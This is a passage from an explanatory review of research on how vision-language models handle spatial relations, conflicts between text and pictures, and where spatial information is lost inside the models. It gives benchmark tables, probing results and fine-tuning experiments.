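| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 91.3% | 65.9% |
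| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 83.9% | 73.3% |

The scores for squares are even worse than they look. On average, 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so leaving every cell empty would get 73.3% of the cells right, as many as Gemini and more than the other two models. Marking every cell as filled would give a precision of 27% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 42%, higher than any of the three models scored.

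The models also failed in different ways. Claude marked too few cells, ChatGPT marked too many on the fuller grids, and Gemini wrote out repeated L-shapes unrelated to the picture. But Gemini averaged an F1 of 68% on the five emptiest grids, so it could locate squares when there were few.

Levental suggests that the models behave as if they had a precise way of processing characters and a vaguer way of processing everything else, though he stresses that he can't observe this from their answers. His results on variations of three of the grids fit the idea only partly. When he wrote a 1 in each black square and a 0 in each white one, F1 was 80% for Claude and 86% for Gemini, but only 51% for ChatGPT. When he used square-shaped characters, F1 was between 69% and 77% for all three.

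The models may have done better with characters partly because they had to answer in characters. They could copy what they read from a picture of characters, but with squares they had to work out the rows and columns first. The characters also mark every empty cell, which the plain squares don't. But adding gridlines, which also mark the cells, raised Claude's F1 by only 3 points, so the lack of cell markings explains little of the gap, at least for Claude. The test used 15 grids and one run through each company's chat app, so the exact figures are uncertain, but gaps of 34 to 54 points are too large to be due to chance.

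The result helps to interpret SpatialEval's grids, where the models had to find animals in squares. Pictures are hard partly because of what they show, since the same models locate marks far better when the marks are characters. Photographs contain few characters and no regular rows, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a photograph of a cup and a laptop.

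## Which does a model believe when text and picture disagree?

The answer depends heavily on the model. When researchers paired everyday photographs with false descriptions, the 2024 model Claude Sonnet mostly answered from the picture, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B mostly answered from the description.

Text that contradicts the picture is more informative than text that repeats it. If the photograph shows the cup on the left and the text puts it on the right, the model's answer usually shows which source it used. SpatialEval's swapped pictures already contradicted the text, but the accuracy scores don't show whether the wrong answers matched the swapped-in picture.

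### Words or Vision: false descriptions

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. The study added three kinds of text to each question. Matching text is enough to answer correctly without the picture, corrupted text leads to a wrong answer, and irrelevant text is a random passage from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted descriptions. For web pages, the text is the page's own code, where a phishing site could plant a false brand name. A sentence before the added text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

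Each model answered from the picture alone, from the text alone, and from both. Deng and colleagues then kept only the questions where the picture-only and text-only answers differed, and computed

text preference ratio = p_text / (p_text + p_picture)

Here p_text is the share of these questions where the model's answer, given both text and picture, matches its text-only answer, and p_picture is the share where it matches its picture-only answer. If 60 of 100 answers match the text-only answer, 20 match the picture-only answer and 20 match neither, the ratio is 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%.

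These are the results with corrupted text:

| Model (2024) | Accuracy on photographs, no added text | Accuracy on photographs, wrong text | Text preference, photographs | Documents | Maths | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
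| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 80.3% | 7.5% |
| Molmo-7B | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 57.2% | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models have a "blind faith in text", and that it is stronger in open models than in commercial ones. There are exceptions on photographs, where the commercial Claude Haiku followed the text almost as often as the open LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and the open Qwen2-VL-7B was close to the commercial GPT-4o. The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points of accuracy on photographs although its ratio was only 29%, so some of its answers must have matched neither.

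A high ratio can be appropriate, since a model that has misread the picture should follow the text when the text is right. Ideally, the ratio would be high with matching text and low with corrupted text. Claude Haiku's barely changed, from 87% with matching text to 83% with corrupted text, and Qwen2-VL-7B's moved in the wrong direction, from 13% to 29%.

Failure to read the picture cannot explain all of this. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 53.6% of the document questions correctly without added text and 10.0% with wrong text added, so the wrong text led it to answer incorrectly at least four fifths of the questions it could answer from the picture alone.

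Deng and colleagues also varied the set-up:

- **Instructions** made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when the prompt told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when the prompt told it to focus on the image.
- **A larger language backbone** helped somewhat. On photographs with corrupted text, the ratio fell from 86% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT to 68% for the 34-billion one.
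- **Order** mattered for Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when it came before the picture.
- **Relevance** mattered too. Passages on the topic of the question had more influence than random ones, even when they didn't help to answer it.
- **Certainty** worked as one would hope. Models tended to follow whichever source gave them a confident answer on its own.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than instructions. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, split equally among text-only tasks, ordinary VQA, and VQA with each of the three kinds of text. This raised its accuracy on photographs with wrong text from 28.7% to 71.3%, whereas an instruction to focus on the image raised it to 34.3%. When the text was right, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.6%. The benefit transferred unevenly. Averaged over the three kinds of text, accuracy rose by 26 points on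 web pages, 5 on documents and less than 1 on maths.

### Is it a mistake to trust the text?

Somebody who writes "the cup is to the right of the laptop" may have moved it since taking the photograph. More generally, what people write about their own pictures is usually true. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model reads pictures correctly 80% of the time, and 95% of texts are right. If the errors are independent, the probability that the text is right when the two disagree is

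(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

The model should then follow the text. If only half of the texts are right, as with the matching and corrupted texts in *Words or Vision*, the same calculation gives 0.20. Following the text can therefore work well with ordinary users but fail badly on this test, although the warning in the prompt should have made the models more careful.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, examined this defence on four open models, partly with Deng and colleagues' own passages. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the texts with random ones, step by step, and measured how strongly each model preferred the text's answer. Their formula for that preference is

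log-odds of the text's answer = w_T e_T + w_P e_P + π

Here e_T and e_P are the evidence from the text and the picture, each measured by giving the model that source alone. The weights w_T and w_P measure how much the model relies on each source when it has both, and π is its preference from the question alone. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation on new combinations of blur and noise. A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse.

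With clean inputs, the evidence from the text, which states the answer outright, was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from the picture. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave the picture more weight. For Qwen3.5-4B on documents, the text's evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the picture's but got 0.66 times the weight. Multiplying the two gives 0.95, a slight advantage for the picture. On real-world scenes the figures were 2.88 and 0.675, which gives 1.94 in favour of the text. The same model can therefore appear to favour pictures on one test and text on another, even though the relative weight it gives them barely changes.

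The defence is only partial, because a model may weigh text and picture sensibly and still answer wrongly if it interprets pictures poorly. Also, e_T measures how much the text influences the model, which can be more than is justified.

Newer commercial models also favor the picture on some tasks and the text on others. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) paired 229 charts with reports that contradicted them, calling the two "Source A" and "Source B" so that neither seemed to be the main one. With the chart slightly blurred, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of the answers that matched one source, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14.4%. With heavier blur, both mostly followed the report. But when the picture showed one written arithmetic problem and the text contained another, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the text in 60% to 66% of cases, even though both problems were fully legible.

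### Believing Is Seeing: pictures that defy expectation

A picture can also contradict the model's language prior, meaning what the model expects without seeing the picture, even when the prompt contains no false text. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied eleven open models with pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They assembled 2,320 of these conflicts and counted a conflict for a model only if that model gave the expected answer without the picture. Their main results come from about 400 conflicts per model.

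They measure the margin, which is the model's score for the first token of the picture's answer minus its score for the first token of the expected answer. Each extra point multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

With clear pictures, the models gave the picture's answer in 64% to 82% of conflicts. They did so less often when the picture was blurred or the expectation was strong, and these two effects were independent. But together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation, so they cannot predict individual answers.

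Most of the picture's influence comes from the object that defies expectation. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, which makes the answer that matches the picture about 2 to 7 times less likely relative to the expected one. Greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13. In a heavily blurred picture, restoring only the object raised the share of answers that followed the picture by 10 to 35 percentage points. Sharpening the object in a clear picture did not help.

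Vankadaru and DuTell traced the evidence through a model by running the model on the original picture and replacing its internal vectors, in one group of layers at a time, with those from a run on a greyscale copy. A fall in the margin shows that the replaced vectors contained the evidence. In the early layers, the evidence is in the picture's vectors. Between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, it reaches the position where the model writes its answer.

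A small set of attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) carries the evidence from the picture into the answer. Switching off the 20 most important heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture, in seven of the eight model designs. Tripling their effect corrected only 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the expectation. The evidence takes the same route when the picture agrees with the expectation, so Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that models override a picture in the same pathway they normally use to read it, and that a remedy has to act on that pathway rather than on the picture.

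Some of these results don't hold for ordinary photographs. Three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 percentage points less accurate when a photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it. That answer was mostly a default "yes" or "no". The object in question affected the models' answers no more than the rest of the photograph did.

A shorter test included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Blur and noise also made these models less likely to follow the picture. They still gave the picture's answer in 83% to 91% of cases when they saw only the part of the picture with the unexpected object, and in 30% to 51% when they saw only a random part of the same size.

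### Conflicts about position

None of these studies gives separate scores for left and right. In the closest test of false text about positions, *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote false statements across video frames, for example that people were getting into a car from the passenger side when they were using the other door. Across three collections of videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 60% to 73% of the questions correctly, Qwen3-VL-235B 27% to 50%, and InternVL3.5-241B 26% to 50%. These scores combine spatial questions with questions about time, actions and objects.

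Text may not be the stronger evidence for easy spatial relations. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) reports that every VLM it tested did better with What'sUp's photographs than with written descriptions of the same scenes. Cluttered scenes could be different. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), prompts misstated how many objects a picture showed, and models stopped correcting the number as the true count grew.

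Habit also affects answers about position, though less than the errors alone suggest. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), 64% of the errors on CV-Bench matched the model's answer to the same question with a blank image, but for most models a similar or larger share of the correct answers also matched. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-VL-3B on left and right, where 93% of the errors and 63% of the correct answers matched, because the model tends to answer "left".

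### Deference or failure to see?

Suppose a photograph shows a cup on the left, the text says it is on the right, and the model answers "right". The model may have deferred to the text, or it may have misread the photograph. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask about the photograph alone first and keep only the questions that the model reliably gets right.

VLMs may misread spatial relations in pictures. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), researchers reversed a spatial relation in a caption and used CLIP to score how well the original and the altered caption matched the picture. The false caption scored higher 66% of the time, compared with about 38% when they had changed a colour instead. A VLM whose encoder has this weakness could follow a false caption because it misreads the picture, even if it does not give text more weight than pictures.

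The model may also be biased toward the word "right". The tester can check for this by swapping the roles, so that the photograph shows the cup on the right and the text puts it on the left. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four models with swapped pairs like this, though the conflicts were not about position. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, whichever source supported it. A test with only one version of each conflict would have counted many of these answers as following the text.

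For left and right, the text and the question must state the same reference frame, or the text may not contradict the photograph. The prompt should also make clear whether the question is about what the photograph shows or where an object is now, since only the second question gives a reason to prefer newer information in the text.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on false statements it had written itself, which were subtler, than on those from other sources. The paper checked this because a model might easily recognise and reject its own statements.

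Finally, a model that has to choose one answer cannot report the conflict. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) showed four older open models chest X-rays with the wrong reports and let them answer that the picture supports the report, contradicts it, or is inconclusive. No model ever answered "contradicts". A linear probe on the models' internal vectors could tell right reports from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing (0.64 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5). The researchers also removed the "inconclusive" option for one model, and its answers hardly changed. They conclude that the models were uncertain rather than hiding a contradiction they had detected. But Eldagla and colleagues did not check whether the models could read the X-rays without a report, so the models may not have seen what was wrong.

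A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of deference. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for cases where a model reads the picture correctly, then switches to the user's wrong answer without citing anything new in the picture.

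## Where in the model is the spatial information lost?

Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a laptop, and a VLM answers "right" even without misleading text. The vision encoder may have failed to record the cup's position, or the language backbone may have received the position and failed to turn it into the word "left". A better encoder would help in the first case, and different training of the backbone would help in the second.

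Researchers have tested both explanations, mostly on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the tests need access to a model's internal vectors. For simple relations such as left and right, most of the evidence suggests that the information is lost in the backbone. The encoders seem to record much less information about rotation.

### What a linear probe can show

To train a linear probe, researchers run a model on many pictures, half of them with the cup on the left, and save one internal vector h for each picture. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

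p(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the VLM. If the probe does well on new pictures, the vectors contain the cup's position in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, put probes after the encoder, connector and backbone and compared the probes' results with the model's written answers. This comparison can show at which step information is lost.

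A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. Suppose each vector has two numbers, where the first is 1 if the cup is on the left and −1 if on the right, and the second is always 0. A probe that uses the first number is always right. But if the rest of the model responds only to the second, the model gives the same answer to both photographs. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answers change.

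A probe can also fail when the information is there. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that this may be true of its own probes of 14 encoders, including those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. These probes use an average of the encoder's vectors, and averaging can blur where each object was. The study also retrained every probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure how well a probe can score by chance.

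### Does the encoder miss the information?

Tong, Liu and colleagues argued in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) that the image encoder often loses visual information. If an encoder gives two photographs identical vectors, the language model that receives those vectors can't tell the photographs apart. They looked for pairs of visibly different photographs to which CLIP, an image encoder, gives nearly the same vector, and used these pairs to design MMVP, a test with 300 pictures.

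CLIP's poor results on What'sUp seem to support the idea that the image encoder loses the spatial information, but they apply only partly to VLMs. CLIP reduces the whole picture to one vector to match it with a caption. Most VLMs pass many vectors to the language model, and these may still contain positions that the single vector lacks.

In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the encoder. Like Yu and colleagues, they blame CLIP's training, and add that VLMs lose further spatial structure by flattening the grid of patches into a single sequence. They compared eight versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using four encoders, each with and without a two-dimensional position code. The code changes each patch's query and key according to its row and column, so the attention between two patches depends on how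 far apart they are in each direction.

The table gives accuracy in percent, without and then with this code. TopViewRS is a test on maps seen from above.

| Encoder | VSR | CV-Bench, 2D part | TopViewRS | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 → 57.2 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 38.4 → 28.3 | 57.7 → 51.3 |
| SigLIP | 54.9 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 34.9 → 29.5 | 43.3 → 50.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 | 42.7 → 48.0 |
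| AIMv2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 33.9 → 33.8 | 51.3 → 56.0 |

For every encoder, the position code raised the VSR score by 1 to 4 points and lowered the TopViewRS score. The plain CLIP version scored highest of the eight on three of the four tests, including MMVP, which Tong and colleagues had designed around CLIP's failures. Alam and colleagues write that AIMv2 did best on CV-Bench, but CLIP has the highest score in their own results. The largest gain was in counting, where AIMv2 raised the score on one test from 46.8% to 73.9%.

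Even the best version scored 60.3% on VSR, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1%, but its training data and scale were different, so the difference can't all be attributed to its encoder. Swapping encoders also can't show whether a VLM does badly because the new encoder misses something or because the backbone hasn't learned to use what the encoder provides.

### Encoders that do better than the whole model

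A more direct test compares the encoder with the VLM built on it. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial models on simple drawings, such as two circles that may overlap or two lines that may cross. The models averaged 58% accuracy over seven tasks. GPT-4o counted the line crossings correctly 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

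The researchers then trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models that scored lower than the commercial ones on the test as a whole. On the circles and the crossing lines, the probes were right at least 99.47% of the time, both before and after the connector, so the encoders had captured enough information for these two tasks.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison that includes photographs. It uses VLMs that each combine the same backbone, Vicuna, with one of four encoders. Training the VLMs did not change the encoders, so each encoder alone and the whole VLM worked from the same visual vectors.

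For questions about depth, the researchers trained a small network to turn the encoder's vectors into a depth map, then compared the average depth inside the two objects' boxes. In the matching tasks, a point marked in one picture corresponds to one of four points in another. They picked the point whose vector was most similar to the marked point's, which required no training. The table shows two of the encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions.

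| Task | Encoder | From the encoder's vectors | VLM's answer | VLM with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | DINOv2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| | CLIP | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Same point, new light or viewpoint | DINOv2 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| | CLIP | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part of a similar object | DINOv2 | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| | CLIP | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |

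On depth, the photograph added half a point to the CLIP version's score. On both matching tasks, the VLMs did about as well as guessing (25%) or worse. DINOv2 had the best vectors for five of the six tasks in the study, but the VLM built on it was never the best. This may help explain the mixed results that Alam and colleagues got from changing the encoder.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that limited performance. The visual vectors still supported right answers after the connector and in most layers of the backbone, with the largest drops in the last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt barely helped. Finally, they trained the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately, on 5,000 examples of each task and with the same number of adjustable parameters. On most tasks, training the backbone helped more than training either of the other two.

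It also reduced the models' preference for particular options. As a measure of this preference, Fu and colleagues used the total variation distance between the model's answers and the right ones:

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is how often the model chooses option i and qᵢ is how often that option is right. On the task of matching similar parts, the distance fell from 0.34 to 0.08 after training the backbone, but rose to 0.39 after training either of the model's other two components.

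The comparison favours the encoder in one respect, because the researchers gave the encoder test the exact location of each marked point or box, whereas the VLM had to find the marks in the picture. GPT-4V's errors on BLINK showed that this can be difficult. After training, the backbone attended more to the marked points, so part of what it learned may have been how to find them. The true gap between encoder and VLM is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table.

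The backbone also does some visual processing. In tests on dividing a picture into its parts, Liu and colleagues found that visual information builds up over the first two thirds of the backbone and then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) interfered with attention in three VLMs that use CLIP. They found that the backbone could largely make up for visual vectors that held less information about their surroundings, so a weak encoder does not always lead to a wrong answer.

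### Does the backbone attend to the right place?

The backbone might also fail because it attends too little to the picture. A common measure adds up the attention weights from a word of the question to all the picture's vectors, but the total depends on how many vectors there are. With Gemma 3's 256 picture vectors and a 24-token question, evenly spread attention would give the picture 256 / 280, or 91%. Where the attention falls within the picture is more informative than the total.

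*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that early layers attend mainly to the text, while deeper layers concentrate on a few regions of the picture. These regions usually contain the relevant evidence, often even when the model's answer is wrong. Masking the rest of the picture raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. This gain is better evidence than the attention weights that the models had not made full use of those regions.

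A model can use the picture even when its attention to it is low. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that the vectors of the prompt's words come to hold general information about the picture. Later layers can then get that information from those vectors, without attending to the picture directly.

### Things with names and things without

One proposed explanation for why the backbone leaves visual information unused is that it compares words instead of pictures. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with matching tasks. Some of the things to match have familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, a star or a celebrity, while others do not, such as a joint in a bicycle's frame, a random squiggle or a stranger's face.

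These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B; guessing would score 25%. For the last column, the researchers picked the option whose internal vectors were most similar to those of the reference.

| What the model has to match | Direct answer | Reasoning first | From internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
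| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Strangers | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

Things without names are harder to match even from the model's internal vectors, so part of the difference is visual. But the gap between the accuracy of the model's answers and the accuracy of matching from its vectors is also wider for things without names, especially squiggles. Written reasoning made the squiggle score much worse, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions. The scores in the last column are slightly too high because they come from whichever layer did best.

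Shahgir and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see names forming inside the model. It takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's vector into a word. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from a picture of a star gave unrelated words such as "and" up to about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and then "star". A vector from a squiggle gave "legs".

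The researchers also taught Qwen3-VL-2B made-up names for the squiggles, using pictures that never required matching. Its direct accuracy rose from 29% to 86% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup", and to 63% when they were random strings. This is good evidence that having a name helps, although the training also made the model more familiar with the shapes.

However, names are not necessary for matching shapes. After training on 1,000 pairs of squiggles to match, the same model scored 98.7% on new squiggles and 99.4% on small mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. The backbone can therefore learn to compare shapes directly, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

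None of these tasks tests left and right. Those relations have names, while exact distances and angles usually don't. If the same explanation holds for spatial relations, models should do better with "left of" than with fine differences of position.

### Sophon: coloured points instead of objects

A test without recognisable objects can separate spatial reasoning from names and object knowledge. For *Sophon* (2026), Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher drew two sets of 30 to 60 points, one blue and one red, on a plain grey background with grid lines. The red set repeats the blue pattern, but shifted, rotated or scaled. The points lie on a line, on an ordinary grid with x and y axes, or on a polar grid, where each point has an angle and a distance from the centre.

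The questions ask whether the two sets are aligned, which way the red points should move, which of two pictures shows better alignment, or how large the change is. These are the scores on the questions that don't ask for a number, next to two tests on photographs:

| Model | BLINK, spatial relation | What'sUp, its two halves | Sophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 93.6% and 94.2% | 51.1% |
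| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 83.2% | 87.3% and 91.7% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.5% | 40.9% and 50.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0% | | 77.2% |

The three open models scored about as well as guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of a rotation. Gazak and colleagues write that open models get 85% to 94% on photographs, which is about right for two of the three but not for LLaVA-NeXT. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-5.4 are level on BLINK's photographs but 30 percentage points apart on the coloured points.

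Thirty untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question, and 71% on the eighth, the direction of movement on a polar grid. Each figure comes from about 90 answers, so it could be off by 5 to 9 points.

Gazak and colleagues traced the spatial information through the open models. Linear probes on five encoders identified the direction of the change 83% to 85% of the time on average. They scored 97% to 100% on shifts and scaling but only 57% to 78% on rotation.

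The researchers then trained probes on the backbone's vectors at the position where the model writes its answer. In the last layer of four open models, these probes distinguished left from right correctly 80% to 86% of the time. The models themselves chose between "left" and "right" at random. When they were wrong, the correct word was usually their second choice.

Probes on the encoder were almost perfect on shifts, but probes on the backbone were not, so Gazak and colleagues' claim that the signal arrives intact is a little too strong. Some of the information may have been lost on the way or become harder for a simple probe to extract. Still, the models had far more information than their answers reflected.

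The spatial information does not seem to be lost through lack of attention to the picture. In three middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 42% to 49% of the attention from the question's words went to the picture's vectors. In one of these layers, the share was even higher on rotation questions that the model always got wrong.

When LLaVA-NeXT received the points' coordinates as text instead of the picture, its accuracy on the line rose from 47% to 89% for alignment and from 41% to 85% for direction. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 76% to 100% for alignment and from 92% to 100% for direction. So the backbone can answer the questions when it receives the positions as numbers.

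This control is easier than it looks, though, because the lists of points are sorted. A model can check alignment by testing whether the two lists match, and can find the direction of a shift by comparing two numbers. The result shows that the backbone can do this simple comparison, but gives little evidence about whether it can handle harder geometry.

### Which layers have to change?

Probes can't show what a model uses, so Gazak and colleagues also trained different parts of four open models on 1,000 Sophon examples. They used LoRA, a method that keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a small correction:

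W + BA

B and A are narrow, so there is much less to train. With the rank of 32 used here, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs about 262,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million.

They divided each backbone into the last five layers and everything before them. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of questions for three of the models:

| Model | Before training | Connector only | Early and middle backbone layers only |
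|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 53.5% | 51.9% | 86.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.6% | 49.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.0% | 70.8% |

In Idefics3, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-NeXT, training the early and middle layers gave 96% to 102% of the gain from training the whole backbone. In Qwen2.5-VL, training these layers did better than training the whole backbone, which reached 64.6%. Training just the last five layers gave at most 17% of the gain, and training just the encoder had little or no effect.

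Gazak and colleagues confirmed this by training both the encoder and the backbone of their models, then undoing the changes to one part at a time. Accuracy fell back to between 52% and 55% when they undid the changes to the early and middle backbone layers, but moved by at most 1.3 points when they undid the changes to the encoder.

Training left the direction that the probe found almost at right angles to the direction that separates the words "left" and "right" at the output. The two were 81 to 88 degrees apart, even in models that chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Since training did not align the two directions, the trained layers must pass the information on in some other form that the later layers can use.

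Gazak and colleagues conclude that training connects the models' answers to perception they already have. The small number of examples and the nearly unchanged encoder fit this view, but 1,000 examples could also have taught the backbone a new, narrow skill. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) similarly found that, on abstract picture puzzles, recognising concepts only required activating abilities the models already had, while complex relations required changes to their core weights.

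### What the training did not carry over

The skill did not always carry over to other kinds of grid. After training on x–y grids alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.0% on them, but its score on polar grids rose only from 50.8% to 51.7%. On polar questions about direction, its accuracy fell from 51% to 26% because it gave answers like "left" where the question called for "inward" or "outward". LLaVA-OneVision improved by 9 points on polar grids, and LLaVA-NeXT by 13.

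Transfer worked better the other way, perhaps because polar pictures show a greater variety of changes. Training on polar grids alone raised Qwen's score on x–y grids from 55.4% to 77.6%. Accuracy also dropped by 11 to 30 percentage points with new colours, although the positions of the points were the same.

Rotation hardly improved. After training on 1,000 examples of rotation alone, Qwen still scored only 51% on its direction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, so the problem is not limited to small models. The pictures do show the rotation, since people's estimates of the angle on polar grids had a correlation of 0.69 with the true angle. The probes also did badly on rotation, so the encoder is more likely to be losing the information here than it is for shifts. A failed linear probe doesn't prove this, because the information might be there in a more complicated form.

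### Do the findings hold for photographs?

Coloured points are very different from a cup and a laptop on a desk, and Gazak and colleagues do not claim that their conclusions extend to ordinary scenes. In one experiment, training on the points raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on BLINK's spatial relations questions from 88.8% to an average of 93.2%, a gain of about six of the 143 questions. The other three models did slightly or clearly worse on BLINK after the same kind of training.

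On BLINK's photographs, the full VLMs scored 69% to 89%, while linear probes on two encoders scored 48% to 62%, the reverse of the pattern on Sophon. Gazak and colleagues suggest that the VLMs score higher because they also use their knowledge of objects and language.

Another, simpler reason is that only the backbone receives the question, so a probe on the encoder's vectors has no information about which objects to compare. A fair probe for photographs would need the locations of the two objects, as in the depth comparison by Fu and colleagues, where the encoders contained much more information than the answers reflected. However, *Why Far Looks Up* found that the backbone's vectors partly mix up distance with height in the picture. Depth information from photographs may therefore reach the backbone and still be hard to separate from a layout shortcut.

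## Which changes narrow the gap?

Training on millions of spatial questions has raised test scores a lot, and so has giving models correct measurements of the scene. Asking a model to reason step by step helps much less and sometimes lowers its score. A higher score can mean that the model uses pictures better, or only that it has learned what a test's questions and answers look like. Researchers check which is true by testing the model on different questions, removing the pictures, or changing the order of the answer options.

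### Eight million spatial examples

In the 2026 conference paper *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues trained existing VLMs further on about 8.5 million question-answer pairs, without changing the models' design. They call the resulting models SenseNova-SI. About four million of the questions came from existing datasets, including VSR and GQA. The researchers generated the other 4.5 million from collections such as three-dimensional room scans, emphasizing changes of viewpoint, which older datasets had mostly neglected.

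The table shows two of the models before and after this training, next to GPT-5 from August 2025. SITE's scores are chance-corrected.

| Test | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 → 68.8 | 57.9 → 64.8 | 55.0 | 79.2 |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 → 43.3 | 31.1 → 38.1 | 41.8 | 97.2 |
| MindCube-Tiny | 41.5 → 85.7 | 29.4 → 73.8 | 56.3 | 94.5 |
| ViewSpatial | 38.7 → 54.7 | 42.2 → 51.2 | 45.6 | |
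| SITE | 41.1 → 47.7 | 45.8 → 49.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| BLINK | 53.5 → 63.9 | 66.7 → 61.9 | 68.0 | 95.7 |
| 3DSRBench | 44.3 → 55.5 | 53.9 → 53.2 | 60.3 | 95.7 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 76.3 → 72.0 | 77.7 → 72.5 | 81.6 | 90.3 |
| Average | 45.7 → 61.5 | 50.6 → 58.1 | 58.8 | |

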